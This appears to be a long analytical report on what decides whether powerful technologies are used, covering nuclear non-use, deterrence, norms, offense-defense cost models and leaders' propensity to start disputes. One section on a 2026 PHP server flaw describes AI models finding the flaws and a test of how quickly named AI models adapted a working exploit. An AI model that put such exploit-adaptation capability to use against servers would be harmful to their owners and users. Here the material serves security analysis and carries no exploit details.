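# What determines whether powerful technologies are used: attack and defense, willingness, deterrence, norms and trade

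## Having a technology and using it: the question and its terms

Governments and armed groups have used some harmful technologies almost as soon as they had them and left others unused for decades. Researchers in political science, strategic studies and the history of technology study why, with nuclear weapons as the central case. The United States dropped atomic bombs on Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945, within a month of the first test explosion, but no state has attacked with nuclear weapons since.

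Nearly 70,000 nuclear weapons existed at the height of the arms race in the 1980s, according to the political scientist Nina Tannenwald in *The Nuclear Taboo*. Nine states still held an estimated 12,187 in January 2026, according to *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026), the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI)'s summary of its yearbook. Russia and the United States own about 83 percent of the usable ones, and Britain, France, China, India, Pakistan, North Korea and Israel own the rest. More than 2,000 warheads are on ballistic missiles kept on high alert.

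No one can reliably stop them, either. The United States has worked on missile defense for more than 65 years and spent about $400 billion on it, yet the American Physical Society's *Strategic Ballistic Missile Defense* (2025) found no system that had proved effective against a realistic attack by intercontinental missiles. The study set a modest test of one missile from North Korea, or ten in quick succession. Part of the difficulty is that a single warhead over a large American city could kill a million people, so a defense that stops nine missiles out of ten has still failed. Federal News Network's *CBO estimates Golden Dome could cost $1.2 trillion over 20 years* (2026) reports the US Congressional Budget Office's estimate that a far more ambitious national shield would cost about $1.2 trillion over 20 years. According to the same analysis, a full-scale attack by Russia or China would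 overwhelm that shield too.

Nuclear-armed states have often fought wars without using their nuclear weapons, so peace does not explain why the weapons have gone unused. The United States fought in Korea, Vietnam, Iraq and Afghanistan, the Soviet Union lost a war in Afghanistan, and Britain fought Argentina over the Falkland Islands. In several of these wars, an enemy without nuclear weapons attacked a nuclear state's forces. In May 2025 India struck Pakistani air and missile bases that probably have nuclear-related roles, and SIPRI notes that both governments then took steps to avoid escalation. In October 2026, with the United States at war with Iran, President Trump ruled out a nuclear strike, saying, "No, I wouldn't use nuclear. We don't have to" (Anews, *Trump rules out use of nuclear weapons against Iran*, 2026).

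Some leaders came closer to using nuclear weapons than the record of nonuse since 1945 suggests. The political scientists Goddard and Larkin (2025) recount in *Nuclear Shibboleths* that the Eisenhower administration seriously considered using atomic weapons to end the Korean War, and that advisers gave President Kennedy a plan in the Berlin crisis of 1961 whose last phase was general nuclear war. In a Harvard lecture, *Reducing the Risk of Nuclear War*, Matthew Bunn (2026) reports that Kennedy put the chance of nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 at one in three, and that sixty years later US agencies gave even odds that Russia would use nuclear weapons if Ukraine's counteroffensive threatened Crimea. Well-informed people expected nuclear weapons to be used. In 1960, the British scientist and novelist C. P. Snow said it was certain that some of the bombs would go off within ten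 years.

### Building, holding, threatening, using

Several decisions lie between inventing a weapon and attacking with it. Someone has to work out how to make it, then build it and keep it, and may threaten others with it, and they can stop at any of these steps. Sweden and Switzerland once assumed they would acquire nuclear weapons as simply the latest military equipment, but never built any. North Korea has built dozens and threatened its neighbors with them. Vladimir Putin has made nuclear threats since 2022 to discourage Western support for Ukraine. Russia has even fired the Oreshnik, a missile that can carry a nuclear warhead, at Ukraine, but with conventional warheads.

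In this report, *use* means employing a technology to cause harm, as distinct from building it, holding it or threatening others with it. Tannenwald draws nearly the same line for nuclear weapons. She counts any dropping or launching outside a test as use, and treats threats and deterrence as other ways of relying on an arsenal. This narrow definition lets us ask why nuclear weapons have not been used since 1945. If deterrence counted as use, as it reasonably can in ordinary speech, every year since then would be a year of nuclear use.

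Under this definition, if a bomb goes off by accident, nobody has used it, though the explosion might provoke someone into using others. A leader who launches because of a false alarm has used the weapon. So has a field commander who fires without permission, and an analyst who studied only the head of government would miss the person who made that decision.

*Restraint* is narrower than non-use. It means not using a harmful technology that one has and could gain from using. The last condition matters because, if Trump was right that the United States did not need nuclear weapons against Iran, we can learn little from his decision about what would hold him back if he did need them. The Gulf War of 1991 is more informative because the United States did not use nuclear weapons there, although Tannenwald argues that a small one would have been militarily useful against Iraqi troops in the desert,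 would have killed few civilians, and would have carried no risk of nuclear retaliation from Iraq.

### The candidate explanations

Seven factors might account for use and restraint. Each leads to at least one expectation that the historical record could contradict.

| Factor | The claim | What to expect if it decides |
|---|---|---|
| Offense-defense balance | What counts is how costly it is to attack successfully, compared with the cost of defending against that attack. | Actors use a technology most where attack is cheap and defense is expensive. |
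| Propensity | Actors differ in how likely they are to use what they have, given their motives, beliefs and habits. | With the same weapon and the same opportunity, some leaders attack and others do not. |
| Deterrence | Actors hold back for fear of what the victim or others would do in return. | Attacks fall on victims who cannot hit back and have no protector. |
| Norms | Actors hold back because of a shared expectation about what they ought to do. | Restraint persists even where an attack would be both useful and safe. |
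| Agreements | Actors hold back because they have promised to and others can check. | Restraint is firmest where cheating is easy to see, and weakens when a treaty lapses. |
| Trade | Actors hold back because war would cost them commerce that they value. | Close trading partners spare each other more than strangers do. |
| Luck | Chance kept accidents and misjudgments from ending in an attack. | Archives turn up close calls in which nobody's good judgment explains the outcome. |

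The offense-defense balance cannot be the only factor that determines whether a technology is used, since if it were, we would expect nuclear weapons to be in regular use. In *Can we survive technology* (1955), John von Neumann, a mathematician who had helped build the American bomb, wrote that offensive weapons had outpaced every plausible timetable for defense and that such conditions would have led to war in any recent century. He declined to say whether they would lead to war by 1980.

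Deterrence is the most common answer, and it depends on credibility and second-strike capability. *Credibility* is how likely the threatened retaliation seems to a potential attacker. *Second-strike capability* means having forces that would survive a first attack and could still retaliate. Without such forces, a threat to retaliate is empty and may even tempt an enemy to strike early.

Norms also come in more than one kind. The *nuclear taboo*, which Tannenwald studies, is the norm that nuclear weapons must not be used whatever their military value. *Non-combatant immunity* is the norm that civilians must not be targeted, or harmed out of proportion to the military aim. Both norms forbid a nuclear strike on a city. But a strike with a small, accurate warhead on an armored column in an empty desert might satisfy non-combatant immunity and would still break the taboo.

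New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian arsenals, capped how many weapons each side could deploy but did not forbid using them, so its expiry in February 2026 affects use only indirectly. Whether any agreement holds depends heavily on *verification*, checking by inspection or observation that each party keeps it. As for trade, SIPRI's director, Karim Haggag, thinks the old assumption that commerce brings peace has given way to governments using trade as a weapon.

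Luck is an awkward explanation for the decades without a nuclear attack because it predicts so little. Benoît Pelopidas (2020), in *Power, luck, and scholarly responsibility at the end of the world(s)*, observes that political and military leaders have long acknowledged luck, while scholars have mostly failed to account for it. It still belongs on the list of possible explanations, because if it explains much of that record, the record is a poor guide to the decades ahead.

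Few specialists back a single factor. Jeffrey Knopf (2024), in *Psychological and Societal Sources of Nuclear Peace*, lists deterrence, the taboo, luck and a shortage of situations in which nuclear weapons would be tactically useful, and thinks each partly explains why they have not been used since 1945. The long peace between Washington and Moscow does little to show how much each factor matters, because nearly every factor in the table favors restraint between two states that can destroy each other. The two also fought no conventional war against each other, so it is unclear whether we need to explain the absence of nuclear attacks or the absence of major war, a point Tannenwald credits to James Lee Ray and John Mueller. Smaller and more lopsided wars are better evidence because the explanations predict different outcomes there.

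### Putting the question so that it has an answer

The question "Will anyone use nuclear weapons again?" is too vague to answer unless it specifies the technology, the kind of use, the actor, the target and the period.

The technology, the kind of use, and the actor can each change the answer. Goddard and Larkin argue that accurate low-yield weapons would make nuclear use less damaging and kill fewer civilians, so an analyst who attributes past restraint to fear of enormous destruction should worry about them more than one who attributes it to the nuclear taboo. Bunn distinguishes striking first because an attack seems imminent from striking to stop a rival's weapons program, save a regime, win an offensive, force a concession, or use missiles before an enemy destroys them. He adds that states have planned or considered all of these. *The influence of psychological factors in the search for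 strategic stability* argues that authoritarian leaders are freer to let their own psychological leanings, such as overconfidence, shape what they do.

Comparing three cases shows most clearly how the target and the actor affect whether a technology is used. The first is a nuclear strike on another nuclear state. Bunn finds it hard to imagine a rational decision to begin such a war, but it might still happen in unusual circumstances. A leader might believe that the other side's forces were vulnerable enough to destroy, or that a limited strike would frighten the enemy out of replying, or might be wrong about what was going on. Analysts of this case therefore study whether forces would survive an attack, how reliable warnings are and how leaders conduct crises.

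If the same state aims the same warhead at a country with no nuclear weapons and no nuclear ally, the physics is identical, but most of the earlier reasons for restraint are gone. Bunn lists this among the ways a leader might deliberately choose to use nuclear weapons. Nuclear retaliation is no longer the obvious obstacle, although Goddard and Larkin point out that an attacker may still fear setting a precedent that others will later follow. The decision then depends mostly on the norm against nuclear use, the attacker's reputation, and whether conventional weapons would be enough. The Strategist's *Hiroshima, Nagasaki and seventy years of nuclear non-use* (2015) stresses that since 1945 nuclear states have not used the weapons against non-nuclear opponents or each other. It attributes much of this to the weapons having stayed with great powers that care about their standing, and warns that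 terrorists with a crude bomb might rush to use it.

Suppose a small group with no territory releases a pathogen, and nobody can trace the release to it. If the group has also signed no agreements and trades with no one, then deterrence, agreements and trade can do almost nothing to restrain it, and norms matter only if its members care about them. The outcome depends mostly on the group's willingness, its ability to get the pathogen, and the victims' ability to contain an outbreak. An analyst can study nine nuclear governments one by one, but not every group that might one day acquire a dangerous microbe. Eighty-one years of restraint by a handful of governments is very weak evidence about how such groups would behave. The philosopher Nick Bostrom based his idea of a "vulnerable world" on the worry that, with so many possible actors, a few willing people would be enough to cause a catastrophe.

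People most often leave out the period. Bunn notes that even a yearly chance of one in a thousand adds up; if it stays constant, it comes to nearly one in ten over a century. A constant yearly chance of 3.6 percent, which most people would find alarming, would still leave a one-in-twenty chance of getting through 81 years without an attack. The clean record therefore makes a much higher constant risk hard to believe, but it does not show that the risk is negligible, and the risk has surely not been constant.

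### Technical advantage against politics and belief

Disagreements about particular weapons often reflect two broader views. One is that any technology that gives an advantage will eventually be used. Von Neumann expected technical possibilities even more awful than nuclear war, and wrote that once they become actual, "they will be exploited". He thought bans were hopeless because useful and harmful techniques are too closely related to separate, and because every ban rewards the party that breaks it. Later writers have offered competition as the mechanism. According to *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), a paper on how AI could erode human influence, Allan Dafoe argues that economic and military competition constrains large-scale outcomes, even if everyone is free for a time to make uncompetitive choices. The paper also quotes MacInnes and colleagues as saying that under competition "what is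 effective becomes mandatory". They were writing about forms of government, but the reasoning also applies to weapons.

The other view is that politics and belief determine whether a technology is used, and that technology mostly supplies the means. Keir Lieber's *Grasping the Technological Peace* examines railroads, the artillery and small arms revolution, the tank and nuclear weapons, and challenges the conventional wisdom that some innovations favor attackers and others defenders. His book on the same four cases concludes that technology is neither a cause of international conflict nor a panacea, according to the University of Notre Dame's *Professor publishes book on politics, technology, causes of war*. Lieber studies why wars begin, which is a different question from why a government already at war leaves a weapon in storage. Still, if politics governs the decision to go to war, it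 probably has some part in the decision to use a weapon.

The nuclear record so far favors the political view, though less decisively than it seems to. The prediction that nuclear weapons will be used "sooner or later" sets no date, so no number of years without nuclear use can refute it. Snow did set a date, and he was wrong. Competition has also visibly affected the step before use: all nine nuclear states are modernizing their arsenals, and none seems to think it can safely fall behind. But no nuclear state has been conquered because it held back. The United States left Vietnam and the Soviet Union left Afghanistan without using nuclear weapons, and neither power was invaded as a result. The Soviet Union did break up less than three years after its withdrawal, but not because of a foreign army. No nuclear-armed state has yet had to choose between using nuclear weapons and being conquered,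 which is the situation where the two views would differ most.

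## Measuring the balance between attack and defense

Analysts have to measure a technical advantage before they can tell whether it leads to use. The usual measure is a ratio of costs. In 1998 the political scientists Charles Glaser and Chaim Kaufmann defined the balance as the cost of the forces an attacker needs to take territory divided by the cost of the forces the defender has deployed. If it takes $3 million of attacking forces to overcome $1 million of defenses, the balance is 3:1 and favors the defender. At 1:2, the attacker needs to spend only half as much as the defender has, so the balance favors the attacker. The same ratio works for hacking or missile attacks if we replace "take territory" with whatever the attacker wants to achieve.

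The balance can depend on the attacker's aim, even when the countries and weapons stay the same. The blog The Course Correct gives the example of a flat country, Countryland, invading a mountainous neighbor, Nationplace. Seizing half of Nationplace might cost three times as much as defending it. But Nationplace has too few people to guard all its land equally well, so the balance might be 1:1 for an invader who wants the whole country. The balance also depends on how losses are measured. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) point out in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* that dollars are easy to count, but each side's perceived losses are often more relevant to strategy. A government that cares little about its soldiers' lives would feel it had lost less in the same assault.

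### Jervis's four situations

In 1978 the political scientist Robert Jervis used the balance to explain why states that want only to be safe still end up in arms races and wars. He started from the *security dilemma*, in which a state that arms to protect itself makes its neighbors less secure, and they arm in response. He argued that how badly this turns out depends on whether attack or defense has the advantage and whether states can tell offensive arms from defensive ones.

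If defense costs less than attack, a state can answer a neighbor's buildup with a smaller one, and the arms race slows. If attack costs less, each buildup requires a larger one in response, and in a crisis both sides are tempted to strike first. Jervis included this temptation in the balance, but Glaser and Kaufmann treated it separately. Separating the two is useful because a bomber fleet can be hard to stop in the air but easy to destroy on the runway.

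Some arms are clearly defensive. Forts and fixed guns cannot occupy a neighbor's land. Russia also made it harder for an invader to supply an army by building its railroads to a wider gauge than its neighbors. Most weapons are harder to classify as offensive or defensive. German tanks broke through the French front in 1940, but French tanks held in reserve could have cut them off. Antiaircraft missiles can only hit planes that come within range, yet Egypt could not have attacked Israel in 1973 without them.

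| | Attack has the advantage | Defense has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| **Offensive and defensive arms look alike** | The most dangerous case. Attacking is the best way to protect what one has, so even peaceful states behave like aggressors. | The dilemma is milder. States of similar size can all be fairly safe. Jervis thought most of history came closest to this case. |
| **Offensive and defensive arms look different** | Aggression is possible, but peaceful states can arm differently from aggressors and get some warning. | The safest case. Peaceful states have no reason to buy offensive arms, and a state that buys them reveals its plans. |

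Jervis placed Europe before 1914 near the most dangerous case, but wrote that it would have been in the safest one if its leaders had understood their own weapons. Trenches and machine guns gave the defender an overwhelming advantage, but the leaders remembered Bismarck's short, easy victories and thought whoever moved first would win quickly. In 1939 Britain and France were so confident in defense that they never seriously considered attacking Germany while its army was busy in Poland, although an attack might have worked. The real balance affects who wins, but leaders decide whether to attack based on what they believe the balance is, so an analyst needs to estimate both.

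### Why nuclear weapons count on both sides

Nuclear weapons overwhelmingly favor attack if the defender's aim is to protect its cities, because no missile defense can reliably stop them. But a state that used them to try to take something from a nuclear-armed rival would lose its own cities if enough of the rival's forces survived to retaliate. Jervis concluded that nuclear weapons therefore have the same effect as a strong defense. In the 1970s the United States spent less than one percent of its national product on deterring a direct attack, and either superpower could cheaply offset the other's efforts to gain the ability to disarm it.

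This also reverses the usual labels of offense and defense. A shield over a country's cities would let its government attack without fearing retaliation, so strategists count it as offensive. Missiles that can only hit cities count as defensive because they are useful for little except retaliation. Small technical changes can greatly alter the incentive to strike first. If each missile carries one warhead, an attacker needs more than one missile to destroy one of the enemy's in its silo. If each carries several separately aimed warheads, one missile might destroy several enemy missiles, which makes striking first tempting again.

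None of this protects a country that has no nuclear weapons and no nuclear ally. It can neither stop the warheads nor retaliate, so the cost ratio favors the attacker whichever aim we choose. Nuclear powers' restraint toward such countries must have another cause.

### How growing investment can help attackers first and defenders later

A single ratio also implies that the amounts do not matter. If $3 million of attacking forces just overcomes $1 million of defenses, then $6 million should just overcome $2 million. Garfinkel and Dafoe examined whether this holds using what economists call a *contest success function*, a formula that calculates the attacker's expected success, S, from the attacker's investment, A, and the defender's investment, D.

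Their simplest case is a search for software flaws. A *zero day* is a flaw that an attacker knows about and the defender does not. Suppose a program has N flaws, both sides look for them independently, and each unit of effort finds one. The attacker then finds A flaws. The defender has found D of the N, so the chance that the defender missed any particular one is (N − D)/N. The number of zero days the attacker can expect is therefore:

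E[S] = A × (N − D) / N

This holds as long as neither side's effort exceeds N, since nobody can find more flaws than there are. With ten flaws, the formula gives these results:

| Defender's effort | Zero days if the attacker makes the same effort | Effort the attacker needs to expect one zero day | Balance, attack to defense |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.1 : 1 |
| 2 | 1.6 | 1.25 | 0.6 : 1 |
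| 5 | 2.5 | 2 | 0.4 : 1 |
| 8 | 1.6 | 5 | 0.6 : 1 |
| 9 | 0.9 | 10 | 1.1 : 1 |
| 10 | 0 | no effort is enough | none |

While both sides know little, they mostly find different flaws, so extra effort by both gives the attacker more flaws that the defender has missed. Past the halfway point, the defender has already found most of what the attacker finds. The attacker's advantage peaks at five units of effort each and is gone at ten, even though both sides put in equal effort throughout.

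Garfinkel and Dafoe found the same pattern in a model of ground invasion. Suppose an attacker can strike a border at ten places and send at most one unit of troops to each. To break through at any place, it needs more than twice the defender's strength there. The defender doesn't know where the attack will come, so it spreads its troops evenly. If each side has two units, the defender has 0.2 at each place. The attacker masses at two places, loses 0.4 units at each, and gets 1.2 units across. If each side has five units, the defender has 0.5 at each place, which is just enough to stop a full unit, so no attackers get across. Real borders also have gaps. Germany got around the Maginot Line in 1940 because France had not extended its fortifications along the Belgian frontier, apparently in part because of the cost.

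The pattern depends on the defender being able to cover every route and on full coverage stopping the attack. Missile defense probably fails the first condition. Suppose a defender fires one interceptor at each incoming missile, and each interceptor has a 90 percent chance of hitting. On average, one missile gets through out of ten and ten get through out of a hundred, so the defender does worse as both sides fire more. Garfinkel and Dafoe were writing about warships, but the problem is more serious for cities, where even one nuclear warhead is too many. They thought defensive drones might do better against a swarm, because drones can hover near the target and take on several attackers in turn, but they were far from certain.

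### The PHP flaws of October 2026

Garfinkel and Dafoe expected automated tools to act like a large increase in effort by both attackers and defenders. An example came in October 2026 with two critical flaws in PHP, the programming language behind about 70 percent of websites. The faulty code, which dated from 2012 or earlier, let an attacker read a server's memory without logging in or, on some setups, take control of the server.

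According to ITPro's *The PHP incident offers some important lessons for IT leaders*, researchers at the security company Calif found the flaws in August with the help of an AI model, though a person decided where to look. PHP's developers planned a coordinated release of the fix, but the details leaked two days early and they rushed it out on October 21. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre advised anyone who could not install the fix to go offline.

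Clubic's *PHP2Shell* reports that Amazon's researchers traced attempted attacks back to October 17, four days before the fix, although the tools used did not seem to work. The first proven success came on October 24, when attackers ran commands on three decoy servers that a researcher at the AI company Perplexity had configured to be easy to attack. Two days later, the US cybersecurity agency CISA added both flaws to its list of flaws exploited in real attacks.

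Far fewer break-ins followed than many people had feared. About three weeks after the fix, ITPro counted millions of attempts but only a handful of confirmed break-ins. Most of the break-ins involved Palo Alto Networks firewalls whose owners had left the management pages open to the internet. Infosecurity Magazine's *Patching PHP2Shell Was the Easy Part* describes the most serious one, in which a Chinese-speaking attacker entered a network affiliated with the US government, decrypted a stored password and then tried passwords on every user account.

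The counts of break-ins and attempts are both unreliable. Some break-ins have probably gone unnoticed, because an attacker could steal passwords from a server's memory without leaving malicious code behind and use them weeks later. The number of attempts is inflated. *PHP2Shell očima CTO Webglobe* (Lupa.cz) describes a Czech hosting company that received thousands of suspicious requests, most of them only scans for vulnerable servers. In December, Irei was still asking whether the security profession had overreacted (*PHP2Shell postmortem*, 2026).

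The case supports one part of the model. Garfinkel and Dafoe noted that defenders gain if both sides tend to find the same flaws. In the extreme case, both sides search in the same order, and if each spent five units of effort, the attacker would have no zero days instead of 2.5. Lupa.cz, citing the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, reports that three teams independently found the PHP flaws within about five weeks, after the flaws had gone unreported for about fourteen years. AI tools seem to be helping different searchers find the same flaws. That helps defenders if they search first, but a hostile team with similar tools would probably have found the flaws soon too.

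In another respect, the model makes defense look too easy. It treats a flaw as harmless once the defender has found it, but in this case about two months passed between discovery and repair, and attackers could use the repair to locate the flaw. The hosting company patched current versions of PHP on its 1,200 servers in about three hours. It had to write its own fixes for the oldest versions and was still installing them the next day.

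Defenders also seem far from having found every flaw. The Blaze's *A huge vulnerability has put most of the internet's websites open to attack* (2026) reports another critical PHP flaw, found with AI in November, with no known attacks so far. It also quotes a researcher's count of 100,000 software flaws cataloged in the first 322 days of 2026, as many as in the catalog's first eighteen and a half years. We would expect the yearly count to fall if few flaws were left.

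Few attackers succeeded, partly because attacking was harder than the alarm suggested. An attacker had to learn how memory was arranged in each target's copy of PHP, which is difficult to do from outside without crashing it. For *Which Models Can Exploit PHP2Shell?*, the security company Hacktron gave five AI models a working attack and asked them to adapt it to another server. Claude Mythos 5.1 needed about three and a half hours and GPT-5.6 Sol about six, while three models with openly available weights failed. Hacktron guesses that many criminals lack the best models, because developers vet and monitor access to them. It also guesses that criminals hold back because stolen data is hard to turn into money and prison is a real risk. If the first guess is right, the balance was less favorable to attackers than it looked. Poor returns and the risk of prison would keep people from attacking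 even if the balance heavily favored them.

### Two balances in one conflict

We usually know who the attacker is when a criminal breaks into a website, but either of two rival states might attack the other, so there are two balances to measure. In the earlier example of Countryland and Nationplace, suppose Countryland needs $3 billion of forces to overcome $1 billion of Nationplace's defenses. On its own, that 3:1 balance suggests peace. But Countryland is flat and exposed, and Nationplace has built its army for attack, so Nationplace needs only $1 billion of forces to overcome $6 billion of Countryland's defenses, a balance of 1:6.

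The Course Correct multiplies the two to get what it calls the compound balance, an idea it credits to Glaser and Kaufmann:

3/1 × 1/6 = 1/2

The product is easier to understand if we group the same figures by country. Countryland pays $3 billion to attack and $6 billion to defend, a ratio of 1:2. Nationplace pays $1 billion for either, a ratio of 1:1. Multiplying these ratios also gives 1:2. Whenever the compound balance is below one, at least one country must pay less to attack than to defend. Here that is Countryland, although it is at a disadvantage whether it attacks or defends.

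The Course Correct slightly overstates its case when it concludes that both countries would lean toward attack. Nationplace has a bigger advantage over its neighbor in attack than in defense, but it pays the same for both, so cost alone gives it no reason to prefer attacking. It may still strike first if it expects Countryland to.

If Countryland fortified its border with a wall until defending cost no more than Nationplace's attack, the second balance would become 1:1 and the compound balance 3:1. Both countries would then have good reason not to attack. But the wall, though a defensive technology, could make a different attack more likely. For instance, a third country might be more willing to release a disease in Countryland if it expected the wall to stop the disease from spreading back across the border.

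### Vague definitions and failed tests

Critics have complained for decades that the balance is too vague to measure. Jack Levy criticized the existing definitions in 1984, and *Does Offense-Defense Theory Have a Future?* (Lynn-Jones, 2001) reports similar complaints about later ones. For example, the political scientist Stephen Van Evera equated the balance with how feasible conquest is, and counted technology, military doctrine, geography, domestic politics and diplomacy among its causes. Critics said that including so much makes the prediction that war is more likely when conquest is easy nearly true by definition. Glaser and Kaufmann's ratio is narrower, but critics said it mixed up the balance with each side's power and skill.

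Researchers have also tested the theory against history. According to Lynn-Jones, James Fearon, Stephen Biddle and Keir Lieber each examined whether some version of the balance could explain who wins battles or how often wars occur, and concluded that it could not. Fearon has suggested that the link to war might be weak because cautious leaders may be less willing to start a war if a strong offense makes its outcome harder to predict. At a conference in 2000, Dan Reiter argued for abandoning the theory. Lynn-Jones, who edited the journal *International Security*, found many of the standard criticisms unpersuasive but thought scholars should stop trying to agree on a single definition of the balance and a single version of the theory.

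These failures count most against sweeping claims, such as that a period was violent because its weapons favored attack. They are a weaker objection to estimates for one attacker, one target and one aim, such as estimates of whether a missile defense can protect a city.

A shift in the balance toward attack could make war more frequent and still reduce the total harm. In *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy*, Bressler, Trager and Dafoe modeled two states that choose how heavily to arm and whether to attack. Both do best when defense is strong, because a small army is enough to keep the peace. When attack is very strong, war is likely but tends to be short and do little damage. The worst case is in the middle, where states need large armies to deter each other and those armies fight long, destructive wars if deterrence fails. I would be wary of applying this result to weapons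 that can destroy a city in an hour, since even a short war could then be very destructive.

### What six centuries of war deaths can show

In 2023 the writer Maxwell Tabarrok argued that technology rarely changes the balance between attack and defense much. His main evidence was a graph of war deaths per person worldwide from 1400 to 2013. The rate varies widely from year to year but has almost no long-run trend, even though armies went from swords and horses to tanks and airstrikes. He found similar stability in computer security, where neither hackers nor defenders gained a decisive advantage as computing became about ten million times cheaper after the 1970s. He suggested that the balance is stable because every attacker also has to defend. An invader must hold what it conquers, and a hacker needs secure computers. He thought anyone who expected AI to break the pattern needed strong evidence.

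Cullen O'Keefe, a researcher in AI policy, replied that war deaths do not measure the balance between attack and defense. That balance differs for each pair of opponents, whereas the graph combines deaths from every war in the world. A strong defense can also raise the death toll by prolonging a war, as in the First World War. O'Keefe thought changes in territory would be better evidence, and they support the opposite conclusion. Russia, Canada, China and the United States now control about 30 percent of the world's land, while the four most powerful groups of 100,000 years ago surely held less than 1 percent. He added that a brief advantage for the attacker is enough to destroy a society, even if the balance later recovers. He also argued that the worst wars had become deadlier, but largely gave up that point after another writer questioned whether so few extreme cases could establish a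 trend.

O'Keefe is right about the measure, because losses can stay level while the balance between attack and defense shifts a lot, as people adjust what they expose to attack. One of Tabarrok's readers pointed out that far less of the economy would be online if modern encryption did not make other people's messages so hard to read. That world would be poorer, but its rate of theft might be much the same.

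Tabarrok's graph is more useful as evidence about how much people use weapons. War deaths measure harm that people actually did, and the rate did not rise steadily over six centuries as weapons improved. Anyone who predicts a surge of attacks based only on a new technology has to explain why earlier technologies did not produce a lasting rise. A level average can still include terrible decades, and the graph covers both world wars.

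### From the cost of attacking to the decision to attack

The balance is most useful for predicting where attacks will succeed. Attackers tried the PHP flaws on a huge number of servers, and most of the confirmed break-ins were at firewalls their owners had left exposed. The balance can also show when rivals have reason to hurry because each believes striking first would win the war.

The ratio of attack cost to defense cost is a poor guide to how many people could attack, because it leaves out the actual price. At 1:100, an attack might cost $10 against a defense of $1,000, or $10 billion against a defense of $1 trillion. Millions of people could afford the $10 attack, but only governments and a few very large companies could afford the $10 billion one. Analysts should report the attack's price alongside the ratio.

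A ratio also leaves out what the attacker would gain. If breaking into a company costs $50,000 and the stolen files would sell for $10,000, a thief will leave the company alone, even if it would have to spend millions to keep him out. A foreign intelligence service might still pay the $50,000, and so might someone who wanted to ruin the company.

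## Estimating how willing actors are to use it

*Propensity* is how likely an actor is to use a technology it has. Breaking into the company would cost the thief, the intelligence service and the person with a grudge $50,000 each, but only the thief decides against it, so the thief has a lower propensity than the other two. Analysts cannot observe propensity directly, so they infer it from what actors say, what they have done before, what their forces train to do, and who leads them.

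Public statements are the weakest evidence of willingness, because a government often gains from sounding readier to fight than it is, and a group planning a massacre usually gains from keeping quiet. Private orders are better evidence. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, notes that al-Qaeda and ISIS told their scientists to work on weapons that do not spread from person to person. A likely reason is that a contagious disease would also have killed their own supporters.

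Past conduct is better evidence, at least for weapons that an actor has had the chance to use. Russia, North Korea and Syria have recently used banned chemical weapons against dissidents, with few lasting consequences (Hoover Institution, 2025). These governments have shown that the ban alone will not stop them, but poisoning one exile is weak evidence that a government would be willing to use chemical weapons against a city.

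Military doctrine shows what a state has prepared to do, though it also reflects the habits of the armed service that wrote it. Doctrine can change quickly when incentives change. According to Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, before both superpowers gained a second-strike capability by the mid-1960s, American war plans leaned much more toward striking first in a crisis.

### What a leader's past predicts

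The best data on propensity concern heads of state. For *How Prior Military Experience Influences The Future Militarized Behavior Of Leaders*, Horowitz and Stam (2012) collected the backgrounds of more than 2,500 leaders who held office between 1875 and 2004. For each year up to 2001, they checked which leaders started a *militarized dispute*, a military challenge to another state that may or may not become a war.

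Earlier scholars disagreed about whether soldiers make aggressive leaders. Some thought military life teaches people to see force as a solution. Samuel Huntington thought professional officers were reluctant to use force because they judged other states by capabilities, not intentions. Morris Janowitz thought officers were often more realistic about force than civilians. Horowitz and Stam suspected that military service makes leaders comfortable with force unless they see combat, which would teach them the risks. They also expected former rebels to be unusually willing to gamble, since most rebellions fail and failed rebels often die.

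| Leader's background | Estimated chance of starting a dispute in a given year |
|---|---|
| No military service | 12% |
| Military service with combat | 13% |
| Former rebel | 17% |
| Military service without combat | 18% |
| Former rebel, and military service without combat | 24% |

These estimates allow for the country's power, its political system and whether another state had recently challenged it. Service without combat raised the chance of a dispute by 55 percent before rounding, and a rebel past by 58 percent. Leaders who had served without combat also started more wars. Combat veterans were about as peaceful as civilians, except in harsh autocracies and military regimes. Horowitz and Stam think people made more violent by combat have a better chance of reaching power in such regimes.

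Countries choose their leaders, and a country with dangerous neighbors may choose soldiers, so a link between leaders' military service and disputes may reflect the country rather than the leader. Combat veterans started disputes in 22 percent of their years in office, compared with 14 percent for leaders with no service, but the gap disappeared once Horowitz and Stam allowed for differences between countries. Their other results held up in several further checks, including one on leaders who had come to power in a nearly random way. *Military Experience and Casualty Sensitivity in Elite Discourse*, a 2025 article in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*, still treats the effect of military experience on leaders as a central puzzle.

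Kaiser Wilhelm II served without seeing combat and led Germany into the First World War, but exceptions are easy to find. Jimmy Carter also served without combat, on nuclear submarines, and Cambridge University Press' *What Motivates Leaders to Go to War* (2016) notes that he was far from the most aggressive American president. The effect of other traits depends on the political system. In *Leader Age, Regime Type, and Violent International Relations*, Horowitz and Stam examined more than 100,000 pairs of states and found that older leaders generally start and escalate more disputes, but the pattern reverses in regimes built around one person.

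A dispute is also far less serious than a nuclear attack. Harry Truman, the only leader who has ordered a nuclear attack, had commanded an artillery battery in combat, so his background would have put him close to the average. I would adjust an estimate modestly for a leader's past. If the other evidence suggests a 2 percent chance of an attack, learning that the leader served in the military but never saw combat might justify raising the estimate to 3 percent.

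### Unusual people and ordinary leaders

A leader's temperament matters less if almost any leader in the same position would attack. Bostrom uses two imaginary histories to distinguish technologies that are dangerous because a few unusual people would use them from technologies that give ordinary leaders a reason to attack.

In Bostrom's thought experiment *easy nukes*, physics turns out differently and anyone can set off a nuclear explosion with a piece of glass, some metal and a battery. Most people would never do it, but some would, out of hatred, greed, delusion or curiosity, and many cities would be destroyed. Bostrom uses the term *apocalyptic residual* for the few actors who would destroy civilization even at great cost to themselves. He finds it plausible that they make up more than one in a million people, which would be over 8,000 worldwide. Punishment would not deter them, even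 if they were certain to be caught.

The label covers people with quite different aims. Someone who would blow up a city in revenge may not want to end civilization, but in the easy nukes scenario, a few hundred such people would be enough to end it anyway.

In *safe first strike*, only powerful states have the weapons, but whoever attacks first survives almost unharmed. Bostrom imagines that submarines are easy to track and missile launches are hard to detect, so neither side can count on being able to retaliate. An ordinary leader who doesn't want war might then attack for fear that the other side is about to attack for the same reason.

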